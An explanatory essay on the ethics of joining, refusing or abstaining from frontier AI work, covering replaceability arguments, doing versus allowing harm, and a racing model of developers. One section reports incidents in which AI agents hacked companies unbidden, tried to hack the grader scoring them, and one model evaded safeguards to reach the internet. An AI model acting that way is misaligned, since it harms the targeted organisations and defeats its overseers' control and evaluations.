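# Moral self-doubt and the corruption of good intentions in shaping the future of AI

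## The question and the people who face it

Moral self-doubt is the suspicion that one's own motives or judgement are worse than one thinks. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the people who build, fund, regulate or campaign against the technology say they want to protect humanity, yet suspect one another of making things worse. All of them want to influence how fast AI is developed, who develops it, what controls bind the developers and whose values the finished systems follow. Anyone with some of that influence faces two questions. Can they stay out without taking a side? If they get involved, how far can they trust their own good intentions?

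A researcher who thinks that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe might get an offer of a safety job from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She would work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. She could accept the job, or she could refuse it and campaign for stricter laws or a halt to AI development. She could also leave the field alone and spend her career on something else. This last choice is abstention, which means knowingly declining to use influence one has.

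Enough people have faced this choice for a careers charity to publish a guide to it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated". The charity counts some safety jobs inside the companies among the most useful jobs anywhere. A researcher there has stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would have outside, and she can reduce risk even if her employer increases it overall. But most jobs at these companies, in the charity's view, mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful systems and leave everyone less time to prepare. Alignment work can do this too, since people adopt a model more readily when it does what they want. High pay also makes it hard to leave, and some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues can change a newcomer's mind through social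 influence rather than good arguments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that he came to AI from biology in 2014, hoping to speed up the search for cures, and then faced "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the danger depended on how people built AI systems and how societies governed them, so careful people had a reason to help build AI.

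Jacob Coxon came to the opposite conclusion while working inside the industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. He resigned in September 2026. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly" and explaining that he left because "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." His job was to make models stronger, so his position differed somewhat from that of the safety researcher.

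Two worries underlie the disagreement. One is that refusing also affects what happens. If the researcher turns the post down, the developer carries on, and either somebody else takes the post or nobody does and the next model gets less scrutiny. If she also keeps quiet in public, other people decide what the law will be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the earlier of his two essays, Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole company, arguing that not building AI forgoes its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

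The other worry concerns her confidence in her own goodness. She wants the influence because she thinks of herself as one of the careful people, but that belief also gives her a reason to check herself less. Coxon thinks something like this has happened at Anthropic, whose staff, on his account, "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He calls entering the race for that reason a "hubristic gamble". A rival's staff can reason about Anthropic in the same way, and then each company hurries because it distrusts the others. A researcher who refuses can also misjudge her motives. She may be protecting her standing among friends who dislike the companies while sincerely believing that she is acting on principle.

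### AI at the end of 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were doing parts of scientific research with little human help. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports two claims by Anthropic, that its model Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, some of them better than published designs by a factor of ten or more, and that unreleased models helped to find a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, on which two major standards rest. AI systems had also acted outside human control. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By Amodei's account they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*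 reports that Anthropic went through 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It also reports that Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test, and that Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. After such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Later in September OpenAI held back training of its most powerful models after one of them evaded safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until January at the earliest, though no incident had forced it to. It also adopted a trial rule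 that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, may become relative to people.

### Who can influence the trajectory

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* sorts people with influence over AI into staff at frontier developers, people with political or public influence (legislators, regulators, journalists, people with a large following), and professionals in fields such as security, law, finance or education whose work affects how others build or use AI. One can add funders and voters to this list.

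Founders and chief executives can act most directly, because they can start, delay or stop a training run. Employees can refuse to do the work, complain internally, pass information to outsiders, resign or organise. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that in July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the United States government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. Recruits have some leverage even before they start work. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, likes this mechanism but suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic,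 which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in the company's valuation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon had described the builders' beliefs correctly. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. (Scripps News reported his figure as under 10%, but the post, as quoted by International Business Times, uses the "greater than" sign.) He added that current models pose no such threat, that Anthropic was "trying its best", and that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

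Funders decide which projects get money. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026, according to KTVU, and charitable donors pay for much of the safety research outside the companies. Officials decide whether to regulate and write the rules. In the United States, the states have so far led on regulation while Washington debates whether federal law should override theirs. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. The White House has also acted without legislation. It drew up an accord that, as Amodei describes it, favours placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and it set up an incident hotline with China. Campaigners try to influence all of these people through open letters, research and publicity. Voters act least directly, by choosing the officials.

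People with more influence over AI tend to be more exposed to the second worry. A founder can move a training run by six weeks, and the founder's fortune, reputation and life's work depend on the belief that the company does more good than harm. A single voter has almost no effect on AI and almost nothing to gain from self-deception about it.

### What would make the choice right

Whether the researcher should accept depends partly on what makes an act right, and moral philosophers give three main kinds of answer. Consequentialism is the view that only consequences count. A consequentialist would have her take the job if that led to better results than her other options, however much she dislikes the employer. Deontology is the view that some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would bring better results. A deontologist might say that nobody may help to impose a serious risk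 of death on people who have not agreed to it. Given a figure like Hubinger's, that could rule out the job even if her refusal left the risk slightly higher. In virtue ethics, the right act is the one that an honest, brave, fair and suitably modest person would choose. A virtue ethicist would ask how five years in the job would change her character. 80,000 Hours, whose advice is mostly about results, also raises that question, arguing that people's jobs and colleagues shape their character.

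Anyone who cares about consequences needs a way to compare uncertain ones. The usual tool is expected value, the average of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and value v₁, outcome 2 has p₂ and v₂, and so on, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher sees a 30% chance that her work makes a future system safer, which she values at +10, a 10% chance that it hastens a dangerous one, at −20, and a 60% chance that it changes nothing. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +1, so if staying away counts as zero, she should accept. If the chance of harm is instead 20% and the chance of no effect 50%, the expected value is 3 − 4 = −1 and she should refuse. She has no data that could distinguish 10% from 20%, so she can choose the figure that favors taking the job without noticing that she wants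 it to be right. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone has a reasonable basis for judging an act's total long-run effects, a problem they call cluelessness.

The values in such a sum should be counterfactual, meaning that each measures the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the researcher publishes a test for deceptive behaviour in January, and another group would have published the same test in March, her effect is only the benefit of having the test two months earlier.

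Amodei claims that Anthropic, by operating responsibly, could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the claim depends on a judgement about how other developers would have behaved. There is some evidence for it. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" of 2023, a set of safety commitments, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents within a year. Amodei also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz gives that drawback much more weight. In his view, Anthropic induces its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and even the best of those practices are "woefully inadequate". The two men largely agree about what Anthropic has done, but disagree about what would have happened without it.

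### Four ways a good intention can fail

Suppose the researcher accepts, and some years later her work turns out to have done harm. The harm alone does not show what went wrong.

It may have been bad luck. She weighed the evidence well before sharing a sensitive finding with two trusted laboratories, both with good security. A theft was unlikely, but a thief got the finding anyway. With the same information, she would be right to share it again.

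It may have been ignorance, meaning she reasoned soundly but lacked a fact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly, may be an example. Many regard it as an alignment technique, and 80,000 Hours says it has helped people control models but has also arguably sped up the field. If some of the people who developed it for safety did not foresee that it might speed up the field, they went wrong because they lacked knowledge. People still dispute whether the technique did more harm than good.

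When her judgement is distorted, she has the facts and her aim has not changed, but she weighs the facts in favour of what she would like to believe. After two years of good pay and agreeable colleagues, she finds each warning sign a little less serious than she would have when she arrived. She would still leave if she thought the work was harmful, but she doesn't think it is.

A person whose motives have changed no longer has her original aim. She came to prevent a catastrophe, and now she wants her company to win or her team to keep its place. If someone shows her that closing the team would make the world safer, she will look for a reason to keep it open.

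Only distorted judgement and changed motives are corruption in the strict sense, because corruption is a change for the worse in the person who chooses. Bad luck and ignorance leave her as good a judge as before. The distinction matters because more research can cure ignorance but does much less to correct distorted judgement, since the researcher has to use that same judgement to assess the new findings. The categories sometimes overlap. If a person avoids finding something out because she fears the answer, her ignorance is a result of distorted judgement.

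Wei Dai, who has written on AI risk for many years, describes how well-meaning people can cause harm without their motives changing over time. In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, he considers the two usual explanations for such harm, that power corrupts and that power-seekers use altruism as an excuse, and thinks they leave part of it unexplained. People who sincerely try to do good also want status, he writes, and others often grant it for the attempt, before anyone has seen all the consequences. On this account, the researcher already had mixed motives when she applied, and the status she gains then biases her judgement towards projects that look good early. Power-seekers who use altruism as an excuse are a different case, because they never had good intentions that could be corrupted.

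The accusations against Anthropic show how hard it is to tell these failures apart from outside. Coxon said in an interview, reported by Mint, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He was predicting corruption: he feared what people would do as the pressure grew, because people who have to race "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That promise is only as reliable as the process by which its leaders would reach that belief, and a great deal of money now depends on their not reaching it. But the company delayed its next model in November though no incident had forced it to, and Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts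 the company, and sometimes doesn't.

80,000 Hours advises people in the researcher's position to be willing to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. This advice protects her well against ignorance, because she would leave if a new fact changed her mind, but it protects her less against distorted judgement, which would keep her from reaching that conclusion.

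## Whether staying out is a political choice

Suppose the researcher turns the job down and keeps out of the public argument about AI as well. She may feel that she has stayed out of politics. People who disagree with her usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. She could have some influence over how AI develops.
2. If she declines to use that influence, she foreseeably changes who makes the decisions, or how they make them.
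3. A foreseeable change in who holds power is political.

They conclude that her abstention is a political choice.

A person who does nothing leaves events on the course they were already on, so she "changes" them only by comparison with what would have happened if she had acted. In that sense, the second premise follows almost directly from the first, because not acting makes a difference whenever acting would have. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much influence she has and on what "political" means. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, a newsletter post from the AI safety group AISIG, defines politics as the sphere in which people who live together make collective decisions about problems that concern them all. Control over a technology that affects nearly everyone fits that definition well enough.

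### Four cases

Axios' *AI makers get political* describes a 2018 speech by Ed Felten, a Princeton professor who had advised President Obama, to researchers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He told them that they had been hiding in their basements while in effect deciding for everyone else which technology reached the public, and that they had a duty to take part in public life. His complaint has some force. A machine-learning professor who publishes her methods but regards policy as other people's work still influences AI, because companies use those methods. She has withdrawn only from the debate about what to do with them. Few people can explain to a legislative committee how developers train a model, and if she declines the invitation, the committee will hear from somebody else, quite possibly a company employee.

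In *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra makes the more sweeping claim that neutral research on the ethics of AI is an illusion. His example is the social network X. A researcher who wants data from X may need an account, which adds to its user numbers, and her published findings change how people behave on the platform. This shows that research affects what it studies, but not that a careful measurement takes a side, since supporters and critics of X can both use the figures.

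The second premise is weaker for an engineer who refuses a job at a frontier developer. The executives will decide when to train the next model whether or not she joins. Her refusal barely changes who holds power, though it may change who does the job. In Bernard Williams's example, if George, a chemist, refuses a weapons job, a keener man will take it. Engineers have more effect when they act together and give their reasons. By 2018 employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed petitions urging their companies to back away from contracts to supply AI to defence and law-enforcement agencies. Unlike a declined job offer, a petition states a demand and shows how many people support it.

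A citizen who ignores AI could influence it only by voting and perhaps by writing the occasional letter to a legislator. If it has never occurred to her that she could affect AI, she isn't abstaining, because she hasn't knowingly declined anything. One could stretch "foreseeably" to cover whatever she would have foreseen if she had thought about it. That seems fair to someone who avoids the news because she would rather not know, but unfair to someone with two jobs and a sick parent. AISIG appeals to the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it. But she still has that opportunity if she doesn't use it, so while shutting her out would violate Dahl's principle, it isn't obvious that her staying at home does.

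The argument works best for a government that declines to regulate. On 29 September 2026, President Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", though the text leaves room for later laws. The same day, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Most recently, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by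 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

A government that declines to legislate still has influence, because it lets the companies hire their own auditors and keeps compliance voluntary. The public has also had little chance to judge this voluntary approach. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without publishing it.

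This government has done more than decline to regulate, however. Its official website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, announces a race for "global dominance" in AI and lists a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Trying to stop others from regulating is an exercise of power. The policy was not the result of inattention, either. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a new presidential task force that must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

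### Effects, positions and responsibility

Calling someone's abstention a political choice can mean that it affects who holds power, that it expresses a position, or that the person is responsible for the result. People often establish the first claim and then speak as though they had established the other two.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. If the professor misses the hearing because she is in hospital, her absence affects what the committee learns, but it expresses nothing and nobody would blame her for it. A voter who writes a protest on her ballot paper expresses a position but has practically no effect. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown because he can't be bothered to move is responsible, even though he expresses no view about swimmers.

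Sætra's discussion of X shows how easily the claim that a choice has political effects can be confused with the claim that it expresses a political position. He tentatively proposes, as a principle critics of X might agree on, that any support for the platform amounts to support for Trump and his movement, because the owner of X funded Trump's 2024 campaign. Joe Biden announced his withdrawal from that year's presidential race on X. Sætra may well be right that this helped the platform make money. But by his principle, Biden was supporting Trump, whom he had spent a year trying to beat. Biden's choice of platform had an effect he presumably disliked, and it did not reveal his position.

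The claim about effects could make every choice political. Someone who buys a phone, moves to another state or has a fourth child also shifts power slightly and foreseeably. If all of these are political choices, we learn very little about abstention by calling it political too. A defender can reply that choices are political to different degrees, depending on how large the effect is, how clearly the person could see it, and whether her community is deciding the matter together. By those tests, the government's restraint is thoroughly political, the professor's refusal to testify is fairly political, and the tired citizen's inattention is hardly political at all. This reply seems right, but it means the argument no longer applies to everyone who stays out.

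### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to leave him in it. This distinction between doing harm and allowing it is the abstainer's main defence against the claim about responsibility, because the AI companies' actions are not hers.

Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that unjustified acts of either kind can be equally wicked.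 In his analogy with privacy, the police need less justification than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. A person who removes an obstacle to it, or fails to stop it, allows harm. Quinn looked instead at the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, she does harm, and if it is a failure to act, she usually allows it. Both thought that rights against interference are stronger than rights to be helped. Quinn argued that if other people were allowed to injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect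 belong to the community.

Fiona Woollard has extended this reasoning to demands for help. In her view, a person's body and belongings are truly her own only if others may not harm them and she may sometimes decline to use them for other people's benefit. The researcher could similarly argue that her career would hardly be her own if she had to spend it wherever it would reduce the most risk.

Foot's scheme separates the cases fairly well. An engineer who joins a team that makes models stronger helps to keep a sequence of events going, and if the result is harmful, she has helped to do the harm. An engineer who refuses only fails to stop it. The professor is in both positions, since she contributes methods and keeps silent about their use. A federal move against state safety laws would remove an obstacle, which Foot counts as allowing harm. But Woollard treats removing a barrier as doing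 harm when the barrier belongs to the victim. If a safety law belongs in some sense to the residents it protects, then on Woollard's view a government that strikes it down does harm rather than allowing it.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not make allowing harm innocent. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that only a muddled thinker would take "I could have prevented it" to mean "I had nothing to do with it". Parents who let their child starve have merely failed to act, but their conduct is appalling because feeding the child was their job. Protecting the public is a government's job, so the distinction excuses a government much less than it excuses a private person. People who give extra weight to the harm they do must also answer the Paralysis Argument, discussed in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025). According to this argument,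 the extra weight would make unforeseeable long-run harms count against almost any action.

### Williams on negative responsibility

Consequentialists generally reject the defence because they hold that only outcomes matter. Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), called the resulting view the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that if I am ever responsible for anything, I must be "just as much responsible" for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about. The doctrine would make an engineer who declines a safety job as responsible for every accident she could have averted as the people who caused it.

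Williams's best-known example against consequentialism concerns Jim, a botanist who wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one captive himself, in which case the rest will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who measures outcomes by welfare) finds it obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams accepts that shooting may be right but denies that this is obvious. He argues that consequentialism leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does. If Jim refuses, twenty people die, but he has not made Pedro shoot them, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

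Likewise, executives at careless AI companies act on their own aims, so people who refuse to join a careful company don't force the careless ones to win, although some say they do.

Williams accepts that the captives' relatives could truly say "You could have prevented it", that one may speak of Jim's responsibility "in some sense", and that Jim could hardly reply that it was none of his business. His case does not rest on a simple contrast between action and inaction, which he thinks breaks down in very difficult cases. He also calls it bad faith to suppose that a person's role settles what she is responsible for, which counts against the professor who says policy is not her department. Williams rejects the claim that people are "just as much" responsible for what they allow as for what they do, but his argument leaves room for a weaker kind of responsibility for what they allow.

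### When one person hardly matters

Even weak responsibility seems to require some influence, and the citizen may have almost none. Derek Parfit took up this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better candidate's AI policy would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The expected value of a vote for that candidate is

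(1 ÷ 10,000,000) × $10 × 300,000,000 = $300

which is a good return on an hour's trouble. But this assumes that she knows which candidate is better. If she picks correctly with probability q, the figure becomes (2q − 1) × $300. At q = 0.6 her vote is worth $60, at 0.5 it is worth nothing, and below that it does harm.

Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to ignore effects too small for anyone to notice. He imagines a great many wounded, thirsty men in a desert and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water. If these people pour their pints into a cart, the men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. No man would notice the loss of a drop, so each giver could keep her pint and truthfully say that nobody felt the difference. If everyone reasoned like this, the men would get nothing. Parfit concludes that each person ought to give, provided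 she believes that enough others will.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued, without appealing to the group, that if many small acts together produce a noticeable harm, some act along the way must trigger a noticeable change, and each person has a chance of performing it. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that a harm can build up without any single step making a noticeable difference. Mark Budolfson later added that even where thresholds exist, organisations often have enough slack that the chance of crossing one is far smaller than a simple average suggests. For example, a senator whose staff count letters about AI in rough hundreds will not notice one more letter after the first 900.

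The citizen can't dismiss her influence just because it is small, but she may ask whether it is real and whether others are contributing too. A well-organised letter-writing campaign meets Parfit's proviso, but a lone letter sent in the hope that thousands of others will write may not. A government can't excuse itself by saying that its influence is negligible, and a professor invited to testify before a committee has very little claim to that excuse.

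### Good reasons to abstain

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan argues, against the common view, that citizens have no duty to vote, because they can serve the common good in many other ways, such as by being good doctors or neighbours. He thinks they do have a duty not to vote badly, since someone who votes from ignorance or prejudice helps to impose bad government on everybody and can easily avoid this by staying at home. On this view, a citizen who knows nothing about AI is right to leave decisions about it to others.

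Julia Maskivker disagrees in *The Duty to Vote* (2019). She treats voting as a duty of easy rescue, like the duty to pull a child out of a shallow pond. Bad governments do great harm, and voters acting together can prevent some of it with little effort from each. Ignorance doesn't excuse a citizen from voting, since she can usually learn enough to tell a decent candidate from a dangerous one.

Brennan and Maskivker both condemn careless voting, but Brennan would have the ignorant citizen stay at home, while Maskivker would have her read up. For AI, the answer depends on how hard it is to become competent. An evening's reading may be enough to judge whether companies should report dangerous accidents. But specialists with years of experience disagree about whether a particular limit on training would lower the chance of catastrophe, so Maskivker's comparison with a shallow pond fits badly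 there. Brennan's advice makes more sense in that case, though it requires the citizen to judge her own competence honestly, which is hard if she wants an excuse to stay out.

Thomas Hill gave a different reason in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979). He argues that a person may want to denounce an injustice, even when the protest can't be expected to stop it, to dissociate herself from the people who commit it, and that what she stands for depends partly on whom she is willing to be associated with. An engineer who refuses a job and says why can have this reason even if the company soon hires someone else. Her refusal expresses a position because she has told other people what it means, whereas they would learn nothing about her view of AI if she cited only the commute.

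Hill's reasoning also makes silence harder to defend when someone already belongs to the group. If a developer funds a professor's laboratory, the professor is already associated with the developer, and saying nothing does not end that association.

### Arendt on refusing to take part

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, defended people who stay out. Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* discusses a justification that many Germans gave after the war for staying in their posts. They said they had stayed to prevent something worse, while those who withdrew from public life had shirked all responsibility and thought only of saving their own souls.

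Arendt's answer starts from the claim that nobody, however strong, can accomplish anything without the help of others. A leader begins an enterprise and many people carry it through. Children obey adults because they are helpless without them, but a ruler is helpless without his officials, so an adult who says he obeyed the regime in fact supported it. Arendt would therefore ask him, "Why did you support?" People who avoided official posts had withdrawn their support. If enough others had done the same, she thinks, the regime would have been in serious trouble even without a rebellion.

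She also rejects the argument that one should stay to choose the lesser evil. People who make that choice "forget very quickly that they chose evil", and the Nazi regime deliberately used this habit. It introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and at each step officials told themselves that refusing to cooperate would make things worse.

On her account, the people who withdrew asked whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and decided that they could not. They did not expect to improve the world. She answers the charge that they had neglected their duty to the world by arguing that political responsibility requires at least some political power, and that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse. But she does not excuse every omission. Pope Pius XII was not powerless, and she calls his silence during the murder of the Jews "an admittedly grave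 sin of omission".

Arendt says that most of her argument applies to totalitarian states, where anyone with a public role becomes implicated in the regime's crimes. An AI company in California is not like that. An American who dislikes its conduct can vote, publish, organise or sue, so she can rarely plead powerlessness as Arendt's Germans could. Arendt's point about support still applies, because stepping back can take power away from those who remain. This complicates the premise argument, whose users tend to assume that stepping back hands those people power. Which effect is larger depends on the work. When Jacob Coxon gave up his pre-training job, Anthropic lost mainly labour. A safety researcher who resigns also deprives the company of a critic. The professor who skips the hearing and goes on publishing withdraws no support from anyone.

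### What an abstainer answers for

The claim about effects is the strongest of the three. People with real influence affect who decides, or how, when they decline to use it. In that sense, staying out is a political choice for the professor and the government, less so for the engineer, and barely at all for the citizen acting alone. The claim about expression is true in some cases but not as a general rule. Abstainers take a position when they make their reasons known, as the Trump administration has, or when their silence leaves them associated with a group they belong to.

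The claim about responsibility is defensible only in a weaker form than its supporters want. Someone who knew she could help with only a modest sacrifice, and didn't, owes an explanation, and she owes much more if helping was her job. A good explanation may clear her completely. If the researcher declines the post and the next model does damage, it is fair to tell her "You could have prevented it", but the people who built and released the model bear more responsibility than she does.

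## The argument that someone worse would do it instead

An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier AI developer may hear the objection that the company will fill the post anyway, so her refusal only means that someone with fewer scruples will do the work.

George, in Bernard Williams's example, faces this argument in a very pure form. He has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health limits the work he can do, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will stay open without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would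 push the research along much faster.

Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept, whereas many other people would wonder whether that could be right. He attacked the older chemist's assumption that predicting what will happen if George refuses settles what George should do. The prediction also needs checking, because in real life nobody could tell George for certain who would replace him.

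### The calculation

The value of taking a post is what you would do in it, minus what your likely replacement would do, plus the effect of adding one more able worker to the field:

V = y − r + a

The last term is easy to forget. If George takes the post, the keen man still has to earn a living, and whatever he does elsewhere is partly a result of George's choice. The figures in the table below are invented, and negative numbers stand for harm.

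| Assumption | George (y) | Replacement (r) | Extra worker (a) | Value of accepting (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keen man would get the post, and goes into paint manufacture if George takes it | −10 | −30 | 0 | +20 |
| The laboratory has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the keen man, and otherwise leaves the post empty | −10 | −6 | 0 | −4 |
| The keen man gets a weapons job whether or not George accepts | −10 | −30 | −30 | −10 |

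George does the same work in every row, so whether his accepting the job raises or lowers the total harm depends on what he assumes about the keen man. If the keen man would otherwise do nothing harmful, George should accept only if the keen man's chance of getting the post when George refuses is above one in three. In the last row, the keen man does the same harm whether or not George accepts, so accepting only adds the harm George does himself. That row best fits a fast-growing industry, since a company that hires every engineer who passes its tests would employ both men.

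George's −10 is also doubtful, because it assumes that he will be bad at his job. If his managers notice how slowly he works and make him match the keen man's pace, y falls to −30 and his presence no longer helps. The safety researcher is in a better position, since her employer wants her to do the useful part well. But if she would achieve +8 and her replacement +5, she adds 3, and she should still turn the job down if she could add more elsewhere.

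Williams would have objected even if the calculation reliably gave +20. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes, explains that his main complaint was that a person can't think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. The calculation treats that commitment as one more item to add up, and the more eager his rival is, the stronger his supposed duty to do work he abhors. Consequentialists can reply that the people whom the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. That reply has force in the first row of the table, but in the other two rows the calculation also favors refusing the job.

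### When every candidate reasons the same way

Suppose the laboratory has ten vacancies, and the applicants are ten reluctant chemists and one keen man. The older chemist tells each reluctant chemist that if he refuses, the keen man will take his place. All ten accept, and each does 10 units of harm, for a total of 100. If they had all refused, the keen man would have filled one post and done 30 units of harm, and the other nine posts would have stayed empty. Each of the ten believed he was preventing 20 units of harm, but the keen man could have replaced only one of them, so together they did 70 units more harm than if they had all refused.

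The argument is sound for a chemist only if the other nine accept. In that case his refusal would leave one vacancy, and the keen man would take it. If even one other chemist refuses, the keen man gets a post anyway, and accepting adds 10 units of harm. So each chemist needs to know what the others will do. If they can talk, they can do much better by agreeing to refuse than by each making his own calculation.

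### A race between two careful developers

Companies also use the argument, including some whose founders entered AI to make it safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every developer tries to build the first powerful system.

In the two-developer version of their model, each developer has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the higher score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but a developer that doesn't dislike its rival will still have a high e if it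 sincerely believes the rival would use powerful AI badly. Two developers that each think themselves the safer one therefore both have a high e, although at most one of them can be right.

Suppose neither knows how capable it or its rival is, and both have chosen the same s. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
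3. It was going to win half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/2.

Both developers keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(2e)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety and no risk of disaster. At 0.8 the risk is 37.5%, and at 1 it is 50%. The technology is the same in all three cases, and only the developers' opinions of each other have changed.

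For n developers the formula becomes s = μ/(en). If a third company enters because it trusts neither of the first two, and enmity stays at 0.8, the risk rises from 37.5% to about 58%. Knowledge can also increase the risk. With two developers and an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to about 67% if the developers know their own capabilities or everyone's.

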